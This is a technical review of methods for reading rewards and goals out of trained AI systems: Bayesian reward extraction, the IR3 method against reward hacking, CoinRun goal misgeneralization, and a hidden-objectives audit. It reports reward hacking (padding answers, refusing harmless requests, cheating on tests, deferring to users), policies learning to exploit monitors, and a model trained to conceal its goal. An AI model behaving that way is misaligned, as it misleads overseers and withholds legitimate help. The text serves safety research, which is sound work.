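Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the posterior. With a separate normal distribution for each weight, this is the sum of log σᵢ² over the weights, and it falls as the posterior narrows. In their ablation on the 1-billion-parameter model, it was −196 after one round and −897 after five sequential rounds. They conclude that sequential updating effectively eliminates the ambiguity.

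Exact Bayesian updating cannot produce this difference from the same data. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of each pair, so it does not depend on how the pairs are grouped. In the politeness example, five batches of 20 pairs give the same posterior as all 100 pairs at once.

The approximation barely changes this. When the likelihood is normal in the weights, the best-fitting separate normal distributions give each weight a precision, 1/σᵢ², equal to its prior precision plus a contribution from each pair. Five rounds add up the same contributions as one. With the Bradley-Terry likelihood, the contributions depend somewhat on the current weights, so the two results can differ, but five rounds contain no extra evidence.

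The ablation's single round may have used less data or less optimisation than the five sequential rounds, which ran for 3,000 steps each, or 15,000 in total. If the single round had 3,000 steps on all the pairs, it may have stopped before its variances finished shrinking. If it saw only the first fifth of the pairs, the fall in variance shows only that more data narrows a posterior, which is already well known. The first possibility seems more likely, because the single round ranked slightly more pairs correctly than the five rounds did (76.0% against 75.2%), while Bou and colleagues report that accuracy rose from the first sequential round to the last. The five rounds were better at judging single texts, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.80.

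A fall of 701 is also smaller than it sounds. The internal vectors of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model have 2,048 entries. If these are the features, the reward has 2,048 weights, and the log-determinant corresponds to a typical standard deviation of 0.95 after one round and 0.80 after five. If the prior had a standard deviation of 1, a common choice, all the data reduced the typical weight's standard deviation by a fifth.

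The number of weights also affects the comparison between models. The 8-billion-parameter model has a lower log-determinant than the smaller model, but its posterior is wider per weight. Its vectors have 4,096 entries, twice as many as the smaller model's, so its log-determinant of −1,285 gives a typical standard deviation of 0.85. Bou and colleagues nonetheless take the lower log-determinant as a sign that rewards become more identifiable as models grow.

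A narrow posterior may not mean that the reward explains the behaviour either. Bou and colleagues suggest that a widening posterior would be a warning that the data conflict, but conflicting data can make the posterior narrower. Suppose the expert in the politeness example had written the politer text in only 50 of the 100 pairs. The posterior would then centre on zero with a standard deviation of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.20, less than half the 0.46 for the consistent expert. No further label can widen the posterior in this example, because its standard deviation is √(1/W + 1/L) for W labels one way and L the other, and each new label increases W or L.

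The separate normal distributions can also hide the ambiguity that the method is meant to measure. Suppose two features, insults and exclamation marks, always appear together in the data. We can then estimate from the pairs how much the expert dislikes the combination, but not how much of the dislike is due to each feature. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and there are enough pairs to add 100 to the precision of each, the true posterior standard deviation of each weight is 0.71, but the approximation gives 0.10. The data hardly determine the reward of a harmless text with exclamation marks and no insults, yet the approximate posterior would put a tight bound on it.

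Bou and colleagues do not claim that their reward is the only explanation, and they list the linear form and the frozen features as limitations. Patel and colleagues go further and prove that their method shrinks the set of rewards that fit, which they present as a reduction in ambiguity. The proof relies on requiring a larger margin on the difficult pairs, and a stricter requirement on the same pairs always leaves fewer rewards. However, the classifier may have scored two harmless texts almost equally. Forcing a wide margin between them would then remove the training reward from the set, apart from versions of it multiplied by a very large constant.

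### Variance and distance from the data

Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and its Mahalanobis distance from the training data. This distance accounts for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. They read the correlation as evidence that the reward model can detect inputs on which its reward is unreliable.

Much of this correlation follows from the form of the model. For a text o with features φᵢ(o), the variance of the reward is

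Σ σᵢ² φᵢ(o)².

Bou and colleagues standardise the features to mean 0 and variance 1 on the training data. If the weights had equal standard deviations and the features were uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance would be Σ φᵢ(o)² and the reward's variance would be a constant multiple of it, so the two would have a correlation of exactly 1. This would be true before training on any pairs, because the prior gives every weight the same standard deviation. In practice, the weights' standard deviations differ and the features do correlate, but the correlation of 0.989 shows that learning did not change the relation much.

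The variance also doesn't depend on which text in a pair is preferred. If all the labels were swapped, so that the original model became the expert, every mean μᵢ would change sign, but the standard deviations would stay the same because the prior and the likelihood are symmetric. The resulting reward for toxicity would have the same variance on every text as the reward against it. A text whose features are all average has zero reward and zero variance, however toxic it is.

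The variance can still be useful for detecting unusual text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tried to tell the resulting outputs from ordinary ones. The AUROC was 0.86 to 0.88 for the variance of the reward, 0.63 to 0.70 for its mean and 0.55 to 0.58, barely better than chance, for a toxicity classifier's score. But a toxicity classifier isn't designed to detect irrelevant keywords, so the distance from the training data would have been a fairer comparison. Its correlation with the variance is 0.989, so it would probably have done about as well without a reward model.

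The test matters most when a policy has really learned to respond to a keyword. The keyword might then be common in the recorded outputs, so a text containing it would be close to the training data. The variance would then be low even though an auditor would want a warning about that text.

### Optimising the mean

For their final test, Bou and colleagues used the recovered reward to detoxify the original 1-billion-parameter Llama model again with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had produced the expert. With the posterior from the first round, the model stopped writing toxic words but no longer wrote in sentences, and some continuations consisted of fragments such as "Edit. And" or "Mcument?)". It was still more toxic than the model trained on the classifier. With the posteriors from the second to the fifth round, the sample continuations were fluent, and toxicity, averaged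 over five runs, fell about as much as with the classifier.

Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the narrower posterior, but PPO used only the posterior mean, the reward Σ μᵢ φᵢ(o), and did not use the standard deviations. The later means were better because they drew on two to five times as many pairs and more optimisation. A single round on all the pairs would have shown whether the sequence of rounds mattered. The scale of the reward may also have differed between rounds. A larger scale makes the penalty for leaving the original model relatively weaker, and this alone could produce incoherent text.

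Since they had the standard deviations, they could have given PPO a lower bound,

Σ μᵢ φᵢ(o) − k √(Σ σᵢ² φᵢ(o)²),

where k sets the degree of caution. Suppose there are two features. The first varied a lot between the texts in the training pairs, so its weight is well known, at 1 ± 0.3. The second hardly varied, and its weight is 0.1 ± 1. An ordinary continuation has features (1, 0) and a strange fragment has (1, 3):

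| | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Lower bound, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary continuation | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Strange fragment | 1.3 | 3.0 | −1.7 |

Training on the mean favours the fragment because the second weight happens to be slightly positive. It would keep pushing the policy along a feature whose weight the data barely constrain. Training on the lower bound favours the ordinary continuation. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β, as in the effective reward for normal distributions, would give the same ranking as the lower bound at β = 1.

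Running PPO on the first-round lower bound would have directly tested pessimism on an extracted reward, because the first-round mean is known to fail. The bound might well have prevented the fragments if they were far from the training data. The variance roughly tracks that distance, so the penalty would mostly keep the policy close to texts written by the original model or the expert. The KL penalty already has a similar effect, but only relative to the original model. A bound built from the separate normal distributions would also be too narrow wherever features had always appeared together in the data.

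This would be a lower bound on the reward that best separates the expert from the original model, so it would not help if the expert had learned the wrong thing. The smallest expert, with 70 million parameters, moved much farther from its original model during training than Bou and colleagues intended, and they read its outputs to check that it still wrote coherent text. If it had been writing fragments, the procedure would have marked the fragments as preferred in every pair. The posterior would have narrowed around a reward that favored fragments, and the lower bound on their reward would have been high because they would have been in the training data.

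## Contrastive inverse reinforcement learning and reward hacking

In reward hacking, a policy earns a high training reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured, for example by padding its answers because the reward model scores long ones higher. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recovers a reward from policies with known faults of this kind. It then looks for the part of the reward responsible for the fault and retrains the policy to remove that part's effect.

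### Picking out the aligned model's response

The method needs only samples from two models: a baseline, and the aligned model that reinforcement learning on a reward model produced from it. For each prompt it collects one response from the aligned model and four from the baseline. A separate network with 98 million parameters gives each response a score R, and training raises

exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(x, yⱼ)),

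where yᵢ is the aligned model's response and the sum runs over all five candidates. This loss is called InfoNCE, and it comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who used it to learn representations of speech, images and text.

The best possible scores follow from the same reasoning as for pairs of texts from a detoxified model and its original. With π_E for the aligned model and π_0 for the baseline, the baseline probabilities of the five responses are a common factor that cancels, and the probability that candidate i is the aligned model's response is

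[π_E(yᵢ|x)/π_0(yᵢ|x)] / Σ [π_E(yⱼ|x)/π_0(yⱼ|x)].

The network matches this when R is log(π_E/π_0) plus any term that depends only on the prompt. If the aligned model is optimal for a KL-penalised reward r, each ratio π_E/π_0 equals exp(r/β)/Z(x). All five candidates answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, as it does in direct preference optimization (DPO).

In the medicine example, the baseline names a dose half the time and the trained model 90% of the time. If one candidate names a dose and four refer the user to a pharmacist, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and the answer naming a dose came from the trained model with probability 1.8/(1.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 69%. With one candidate of each kind, the probability is 90%. Both figures follow from the same reward gap, log 9 = 2.2, which is the difference between the two log-ratio rewards, estimated here from samples.

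As the example suggests, the number of baseline responses does not affect what the network should learn. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove that this kind of contest converges to the right answer as the data grows, with any number of alternatives, even when Z varies by prompt. A network that classified one response at a time would also need to learn Z(x). In the IR3 experiments, going from one baseline response to four raised the rank correlation with the training reward from 0.86 to 0.89. Going to sixteen raised it only to 0.90 and took almost four times the compute.

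Like other log-ratio rewards, the scores are determined only up to a constant for each prompt. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi et al., 2025) removes this freedom by sometimes giving the network a set in which no candidate comes from the aligned model and training it to recognise such sets. The network then learns the ratio π_E/π_0 itself. The reward would still not be fully determined, because the ratio leaves out β log Z(x) and the reward's scale is unknown unless the analyst knows β.

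### How close the copy was

Beigi and colleagues tested the recovery on Llama-2-7B with five public reward models, each serving in turn as the training reward. The rank correlation between the recovered and training rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the Pearson correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91. The abstract reports 0.89, and the introduction reports at least 0.89 for every reward model, but only one of the five reached that rank correlation. The two rewards ranked a pair of responses the same way 84% to 88% of the time. These are strong results, but the paper does not state whether the correlations compare responses to the same prompt or pool different prompts. If they pool prompts, the network must have approximated constants that its training loss does not determine.

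The top 10% of responses under each reward overlapped by 89% to 93%. If both rewards followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.91 would imply an overlap of about 70%, so either the rewards agree much better at the top than elsewhere or the overlap measures something different. This matters because most hacked responses are at the top.

To test the recovered reward, Beigi and colleagues used it to train the baseline again and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting models with the original aligned model. The copies won between 45.8% and 49.2% of the comparisons. A perfect copy would win half. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the copies scored at most 0.6 points below the original.

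A second table compares ways of copying the aligned model:

| Method | Average training reward | Wins against the aligned model | KL divergence from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no copying | 2.15 | 18.2% | 0.046 |
| Imitating its outputs | 3.78 | 38.5% | 0.044 |
| Training on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% | 0.024 |
| DPO, preferring its outputs to the baseline's | 4.52 | 49.6% | 0.018 |
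| The aligned model itself | 4.55 | 50.0% | 0 |

Training on the recovered reward brought the policy 94% of the way from the baseline's training reward to the aligned model's, but closed only about half of the KL divergence from the aligned model. The reported divergences are probably averages per token. If the baseline's 0.046 were the divergence over whole responses, the baseline would have to win at least 35% of comparisons with the aligned model, and it wins fewer. At 0.024 per token, a response of 200 tokens accumulates a divergence of 4.8, so the policy often writes things that the aligned model would be unlikely to write, although GPT-4 rates the two models' responses about equally.

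DPO copied the aligned model more accurately because the aligned model itself minimizes DPO's loss at β = 1. With one baseline response per prompt, the contrastive loss above is the same as DPO's, except that DPO uses the policy's own log-ratio as the score. Beigi and colleagues accept slightly lower accuracy because a separate network can be decomposed.

### Splitting the reward into features

The network's last layer is linear, so the reward is a weighted sum of the entries in its final internal vector. Single entries rarely mean anything to a reader. Beigi and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger dictionary. Its training loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and, separately, errors in the reward computed from that vector. The reward then becomes a scorecard,

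R = Σ ωᵢ fᵢ + c,

where fᵢ is how active feature i is in the response, ωᵢ is a fixed weight and c is a constant.

Other papers have applied sparse autoencoders to ordinary reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a new reward model, while *SteerRM* (2026) uses one to reduce biases in existing reward models, such as a preference for certain formatting. IR3 applies them to a reward inferred from a trained policy.

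The next step requires examples of the fault, between about 100 and 500 responses that earned a high training reward by hacking. For each feature, the method averages its contribution ωᵢfᵢ over these examples, subtracts the feature's usual contribution and divides by its usual standard deviation. It flags features whose average contribution is positive and whose index exceeds 2. Here is an invented scorecard:

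| Feature | Usual contribution | Average on hacked examples | Index | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.25 | No |
| Repeats earlier points | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Contradicts itself | −0.1 ± 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.5 | No |

Answering the question contributes most to the hacked responses, but it contributes about as much to any response, so the method leaves it alone.

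The comparison group is a weakness because the hacked examples all have high rewards, while the usual contributions come from responses in general. A feature typical of good, high-scoring answers could therefore look unusually active. Comparing hacked responses with clean ones that earned equally high rewards would avoid this.

### Detecting and repairing the hacks

The experiments cover three kinds of reward hacking. In the synthetic setting, the policy trains on an imperfect reward model while a second reward model serves as the true reward. In the length setting, the policy writes longer answers that are no better. In the caution setting, it refuses harmless requests.

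For length, the method flagged 22 features, which GPT-4o described as elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For caution, the method flagged 19, covering refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. The descriptions are plausible, but GPT-4o wrote them after seeing only text from the hacked examples. A feature it called "restatement" might also be active in a good summary.

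To detect hacked responses, Beigi and colleagues used the size of the flagged part of the reward. The AUROCs for telling hacked responses from clean ones were:

| Regime | Training reward | Simple rule for the regime | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The improvement is substantial, even over the length rule in the regime where that rule works best. The abstract also claims over 90% precision in identifying hacking features, but the results tables do not include precision.

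The paper proposes four repairs, all starting from the aligned model. The first trains it on the clean part of the reward and drops the flagged part. The second also subtracts the flagged part, multiplied by a constant η. The third caps the average flagged reward, typically at 10% to 20% of its original level, and adjusts the penalty automatically to stay under the cap. The fourth, distillation, draws 16 responses per prompt from the aligned model, picks the one with the highest penalised reward, discards it if its flagged part is too large, and fine-tunes the model on the remaining responses. Distillation takes 5 to 10 GPU-hours, compared with 20 to 50 for the others.

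Dropping the flagged part can leave the hacking in place, because the first three repairs penalise distance from the *aligned* model, which already hacks. Suppose a short answer and a padded one are equally good, the baseline gives each 50% of the time, and the aligned model gives the padded one 90% of the time. The clean rewards are equal, so training on them leaves the padded answer at 90%. Subtracting the flagged part with η equal to the KL weight β restores the baseline's 50%. With η = 1 and β = 0.1, the starting KL weight in these runs, the optimal policy would almost never give the longer answer, which is a problem if some questions need one. If the repairs penalised distance from the baseline instead, dropping the flagged part would remove its effect on the policy.

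In practice, all four repairs helped:

| Method | True reward, synthetic regime | Answers both longer and worse | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.52 | 42% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 3.78 | 35% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Drop flagged part | 4.21 | 21% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalise flagged part | 4.38 | 16% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Cap flagged part | 4.35 | 15% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
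| Distillation | 4.12 | 24% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Dropping the flagged part probably works because training strengthens the clean part, so the unchanged preference for padding matters relatively less. The values in the last column are reassuring because a repair that simply suppressed refusals would have lowered them. The evidence on other side effects is weaker. According to the abstract, capabilities stay within 3% of the original model, but the knowledge and mathematics scores in the tables are for the copies from the forward check, not the repaired models.

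### Flagged features and lower bounds

Penalising a flagged feature and pessimism both subtract something from the reward, but in different places. Suppose someone has flagged padding, and the recovered reward assigns it a value of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.1, because thousands of samples contained padding. The recovered reward also assigns a rare phrase a value of 0.5 with a standard error of 1.0.

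| | Recovered reward | Lower bound, one standard error | Flagged part penalised, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 1.9 | −2.0 |
| Rare phrase | 0.5 ± 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The lower bound barely reduces the reward for padding because there is no doubt that the policy favours it. The flag removes the incentive to pad but does nothing about the phrase, which could become the next hack once training pushes the policy towards it. The lower bound requires an uncertainty estimate, which Bou and colleagues have and IR3 lacks, while the flag requires someone to have already seen the fault.

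Beigi and colleagues ran each recovery experiment with three random seeds, so they could have used the lowest of the three recovered rewards as a rough lower bound. But all three rewards would have favored padding, just as PEPO's policies share the errors in their labels.

The same group's *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the limits of ensembles, although for explicit reward models. Before reinforcement learning, a Llama model gave way to users who disputed its correct answers 34.1% of the time. This rate rose to 67.6% after training on a single reward model, and to 49.8% after training on the average of several independently trained reward models. The rate of cheating on programming tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% with one reward model and to 40.6% with the ensemble. An average is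 not a lower bound, so these results do not test pessimism directly. Beigi and colleagues also tested a method that uses disagreement within an ensemble to find adversarial examples. They attribute its weaker results to biases that the reward models share from their training data.

Their own method did better, with rates of 36.4% and 18.4%. It trains one policy to exploit the reward model and a classifier to detect the exploitation, then lowers the reward of responses that the classifier flags as likely exploits. The classifier's examples of genuine responses are human-preferred responses that also pass a task-specific check, and the ensemble does not have this information.

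Penalising flagged behaviour has risks. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking in programming tasks, reports that penalising flagged responses reduces hacking more than screening them out of training. But when the monitors were less accurate, the penalties reduced coding performance more, and some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitors. IR3's flagged features are a monitor of this kind, so a policy trained against them could learn a form of padding they do not detect.

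### Where the verdict comes from

A successful recovery reproduces the faults in the original reward, so if a model pads its answers, a policy trained on the reward recovered from it will pad too. The forward check measures only whether the copy resembles the original, so it would come out near 50% whether the original policy is hacked or well-behaved. A correlation of 0.89 with a flawed reward model means that the recovered reward has most of the same flaws.

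The recovered reward gives positive weights to both restatement and helpfulness, and nothing in it marks padding as a mistake. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) describes hacking as the case where pursuing a proxy reward makes a system do worse at the true objective, so identifying it requires a second standard. IR3 uses another reward model as that standard in the synthetic regime and a set of hacked examples in the diagnosis. If that set instead contained justified refusals of dangerous requests, the same calculation would flag the features behind the refusals, and the repairs would train the model to comply.

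Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting hacked examples requires some knowledge of what hacking looks like, which limits the method for hacks that nobody has anticipated. The scorecard could still help with these, because an auditor could read the features with the largest contributions and object to one of them without having any examples. The auditor's judgement would then be the second standard, and the extraction would have made the policy's preferences easier to inspect.

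Even a perfectly recovered reward would reflect only what training changed. It is a log-ratio between the trained model and the baseline, so it is zero for any habit the two share equally. If the baseline already flattered its users and reinforcement learning left that unchanged, the recovered reward would not show the flattery.

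## Agents that learned a goal nobody intended

In the *IR³* experiments, a reward that matched the training reward also described the policy well. After goal misgeneralization, the policy pursues a different goal, so a correctly extracted reward should differ from the training reward.

### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

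Counting coins understates this failure because an agent that runs to the right collects many of them by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. They think the difference plausibly comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

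The problem shrank a lot when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and more randomisation helped further. But this remedy requires developers to know which feature of the training levels is misleading.

Finding out what the agent pursues instead of the coin takes more work. Every level ends in a wall, so the agent's goal could be to move right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The training algorithm, PPO, also produces a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic's estimate, however, was highest just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on it.

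One training run therefore produced two wrong goals. A method that infers the reward from the agent's actions, such as IQ-Learn, would find a reward for moving right, while an analyst who took the critic's estimates as the agent's values would find one for reaching the wall.

### Which goal the rollouts fit

Suppose an analyst runs inverse reinforcement learning on rollouts from the training levels, using a reward of *a* for touching the coin and *b* for reaching the end. The two always happen together in these levels, so only the sum *a* + *b* affects the agent's behaviour. If the sum is 10, the rewards (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all fit every rollout equally well.

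The recovered reward depends on the method. Bayesian inference returns whatever the prior favoured, and a method that prefers small squared weights returns the weights (5, 5). If the analyst considered only the coin, the method returns a reward for the coin and the fit looks perfect.

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity experimental and distinguish it from harmless ambiguities such as the scale of the reward. In experimental ambiguity, the possible rewards would lead to different behaviour in some situation the analyst has not observed, such as a level where the coin has been moved. Suppose the agent is soft-optimal with λ = 1 and has to choose between taking the coin, which ends the episode, and running to the end. If the goal it pursues is worth 2 more than the alternative, an agent that wants the coin runs to the end 12% of the time, and one that wants the end does so 88%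 of the time. After five levels in which the agent runs to the end, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 that the end is its goal.

As with the agent that headed for red furniture, this diagnosis makes planning for the worst of the remaining rewards less protective. With only the training rollouts, the most cautious plan is to reach the end and then go back for the coin, but once the moved-coin rollouts are included, the most cautious plan is to ignore the coin.

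Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied CoinRun agents that could ask for help. Asking consistently improved performance, but further investigation suggested that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, a reward built from the agent's own internal features, as in the audits of detoxified language models, could not include the coin. An error bar computed from those features would also not widen when the coin moved.

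Recent audits of language models have not tested whether reward extraction can recover a goal nobody intended. Bou and colleagues present their method as a way to verify which goals a language model is optimising, but they trained each expert on a known reward and checked the result against that reward. For a CoinRun agent that learned an unintended goal, a close match with the training reward would mean the extraction had failed.

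Langosco and colleagues did a similar calculation in a toy case. They scripted paths on a 20-by-20 grid and compared how probable each path was for an agent heading for some goal with how probable it was for a "device", a fixed rule that picks a direction from what is in the next cell. When the goal had moved and the paths still led to its old location, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. Paths that wandered randomly from unfamiliar starting points got 0.07. For the first set of paths, the same formula would put nearly all the weight on the old location as the goal. But the paths were scripted, and the list of candidate goals was certain to include the right one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

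In a new environment, an agent's beliefs are uncertain as well as its reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's whole model of the world as only partly identifiable from its behaviour. For example, an agent might skip a coin because it does not want it, or because it mistakes the coin for an obstacle.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, and the agents chose the gem 89% of the time. A natural interpretation is that such agents respond more to colour than to shape.

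Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found a less intuitive explanation. They first trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

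The agent receives an image as red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Agents that use the green channel also respond to a green line, which can look like a preference for shape. On black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line. Each agent's preference between these two lines explained 56% of the variation in how the agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

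Differences between seeds are what an ensemble needs in order to disagree. Suppose a developer trains one agent that uses only the red channel and another that uses only the green, and takes the lower of their two rewards for each object:

| Object | Red-channel agent | Green-channel agent | Lower reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red line | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 1 | 0 |

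The lower bound is low for both lines and high for the gem. If the designers wanted lines, maximizing it leads to the wrong choice in every maze that contains a gem. The two agents learned different channels, but neither learned the shape. In CoinRun, agents may not differ in any useful way, because Langosco and colleagues found the same misgeneralization across several seeds.

An ensemble would protect better against an unusual training run. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one was both very capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If we took the lowest of the rewards read from that agent and any two or three others, the preference for the gem would probably disappear.

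### Reward hypotheses from the data

Armstrong and colleagues kept the coin reward as a candidate by looking for rewards in the training data instead of the policy. They first trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, saving its images and recording which ones came with a reward. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by going right, without any information about rewards. They saved images from the first 50 steps.

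Their algorithm, ACE, used the new images to produce two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. ACE is proprietary, and they say only that it uses unlabelled data and diversification. A published method that they cite trains one network with several outputs. Each output has to predict the known labels, and a penalty discourages the outputs from making related predictions on unlabelled data. On CoinRun, this would favour pairs of rewards that agree when the coin is at the end and differ when it is not.

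They then tried two ways of using the hypotheses. In the first, a "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two rewards. In the second, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each hypothesis and chose the right hypothesis, and another agent trained for 100,000 more steps on that reward alone.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
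| Average of the two hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The coin was present whenever the training levels gave a reward, so the data support the coin as a hypothesis even if the standard agent ignores it. The new levels can't rule out this hypothesis either, because they show where coins can be but not how the agent responds to them. Rollouts of the standard agent in the new levels would have ruled it out.

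Maximising the average reward often leads to the same choice as pessimism, but not always. Suppose a level has two routes to the end. The safe one gets there 90% of the time but misses the coin. The dangerous one passes the coin just before the end, and the agent gets both 40% of the time and otherwise dies before reaching either. Averaged over the two hypotheses, the reward is 0.45 for the safe route and 0.40 for the dangerous one, so an agent that maximises the average skips the coin. The worst-case reward is 0 for the safe route and 0.40 for the dangerous one, so a pessimistic agent tries for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues did not test a pessimistic agent, but it might have collected more coins than the one that maximised the average.

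The results are encouraging, but they come from a single game and an unpublished algorithm. The method also depends on the second hypothesis being the right one. A different split of the rewards could have separated "reach the wall" from "move right", and an agent that was cautious about which of those two was right would still have ignored the coin. Someone would also need to notice that the game had changed before they could collect the new images.

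### Whether a policy pursues any reward

All of these methods assume that a policy has a goal that can be written as a reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an influential 2022 essay, argues against a common reason for this assumption. It is about deep reinforcement learning with model-free policy gradients, the family that includes PPO. In these algorithms, a reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to recur, but the essay argues that this doesn't make the agent want reward.

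Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever the network was doing at the time, such as recognising trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behaviour, but nothing in its training strengthened a desire for the button. Training selects agents for getting high reward, which is the usual objection to this account, but the essay answers that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object, agents that seek red objects do just as well. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't settle whether trained agents will seek reward, because they rely on a degree of exploration that real agents never carry out.

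Some of the essay's claims are tentative, and it allows that other algorithms may produce agents that do pursue reward. A later review agreed that people often take the connection for granted, but thought there were reasonable arguments for reward-seeking as a hypothesis and that the essay might go a bit too far. Replies on both sides have appeared as recently as 2026.

So far, the objection supports reading a goal out of the policy, because it means that developers cannot assume the training reward is the goal. But a network could also be a collection of habits that apply in different situations, with no single reward behind them. One agent trained by Langosco and colleagues looks rather like this. During training, it earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening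 the last chest, though half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. "Collect keys" describes most of this behaviour, but a reward based on the number of keys collected would not predict the attempts to collect keys it already had.

A reward isn't informative just because it fits the policy, since λ log π(a|s) fits any policy that gives every action some probability. The reward also needs to be much simpler than the policy and still predict what the policy will do in situations that weren't used to fit the reward.

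In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. In the test mazes, they placed pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object with the Bradley-Terry model, using the agent's choices in place of a labeller's. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, so this is good evidence that a short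 behavioural description can predict what an agent does, whether or not its network contains anything like a goal.

The scores also revealed goals that the most recent training had not rewarded. Features of the first object kept some of their value after training on the second, even when the second object did not share them. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to inverse reinforcement learning on misgeneralised agents, although it scores only the objects and not the steps along the way. It needed test mazes with objects that differed from those in training, and rollouts from the training mazes alone would have revealed little.

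Brown and Young then predicted each agent's preferences from its training history, without looking at its behaviour. In their model, training on an object raises its value to a fixed level, and other objects gain value according to their similarity to it. For example, if shape counts four times as much as colour towards similarity and an agent trains only on a red cross, a blue cross gets four fifths of the red cross's value and a red ring gets one fifth. The model has 57 fitted parameters shared by 298 agents, each with 4.8 million weights. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. Shape mattered more than colour in these mazes, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw. Each agent had only one seed.

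### Finding a planted goal

In the maze experiments, moving the objects reveals that the agent learned the wrong goal. Language models may be harder to check because a model could learn to conceal its goal. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) tested whether other researchers could find a goal planted in a model.

The developers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about these errors through documents written for the purpose, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, along with new errors introduced during testing. The developers concluded that it had learned a general goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly. They also trained it not to admit this.

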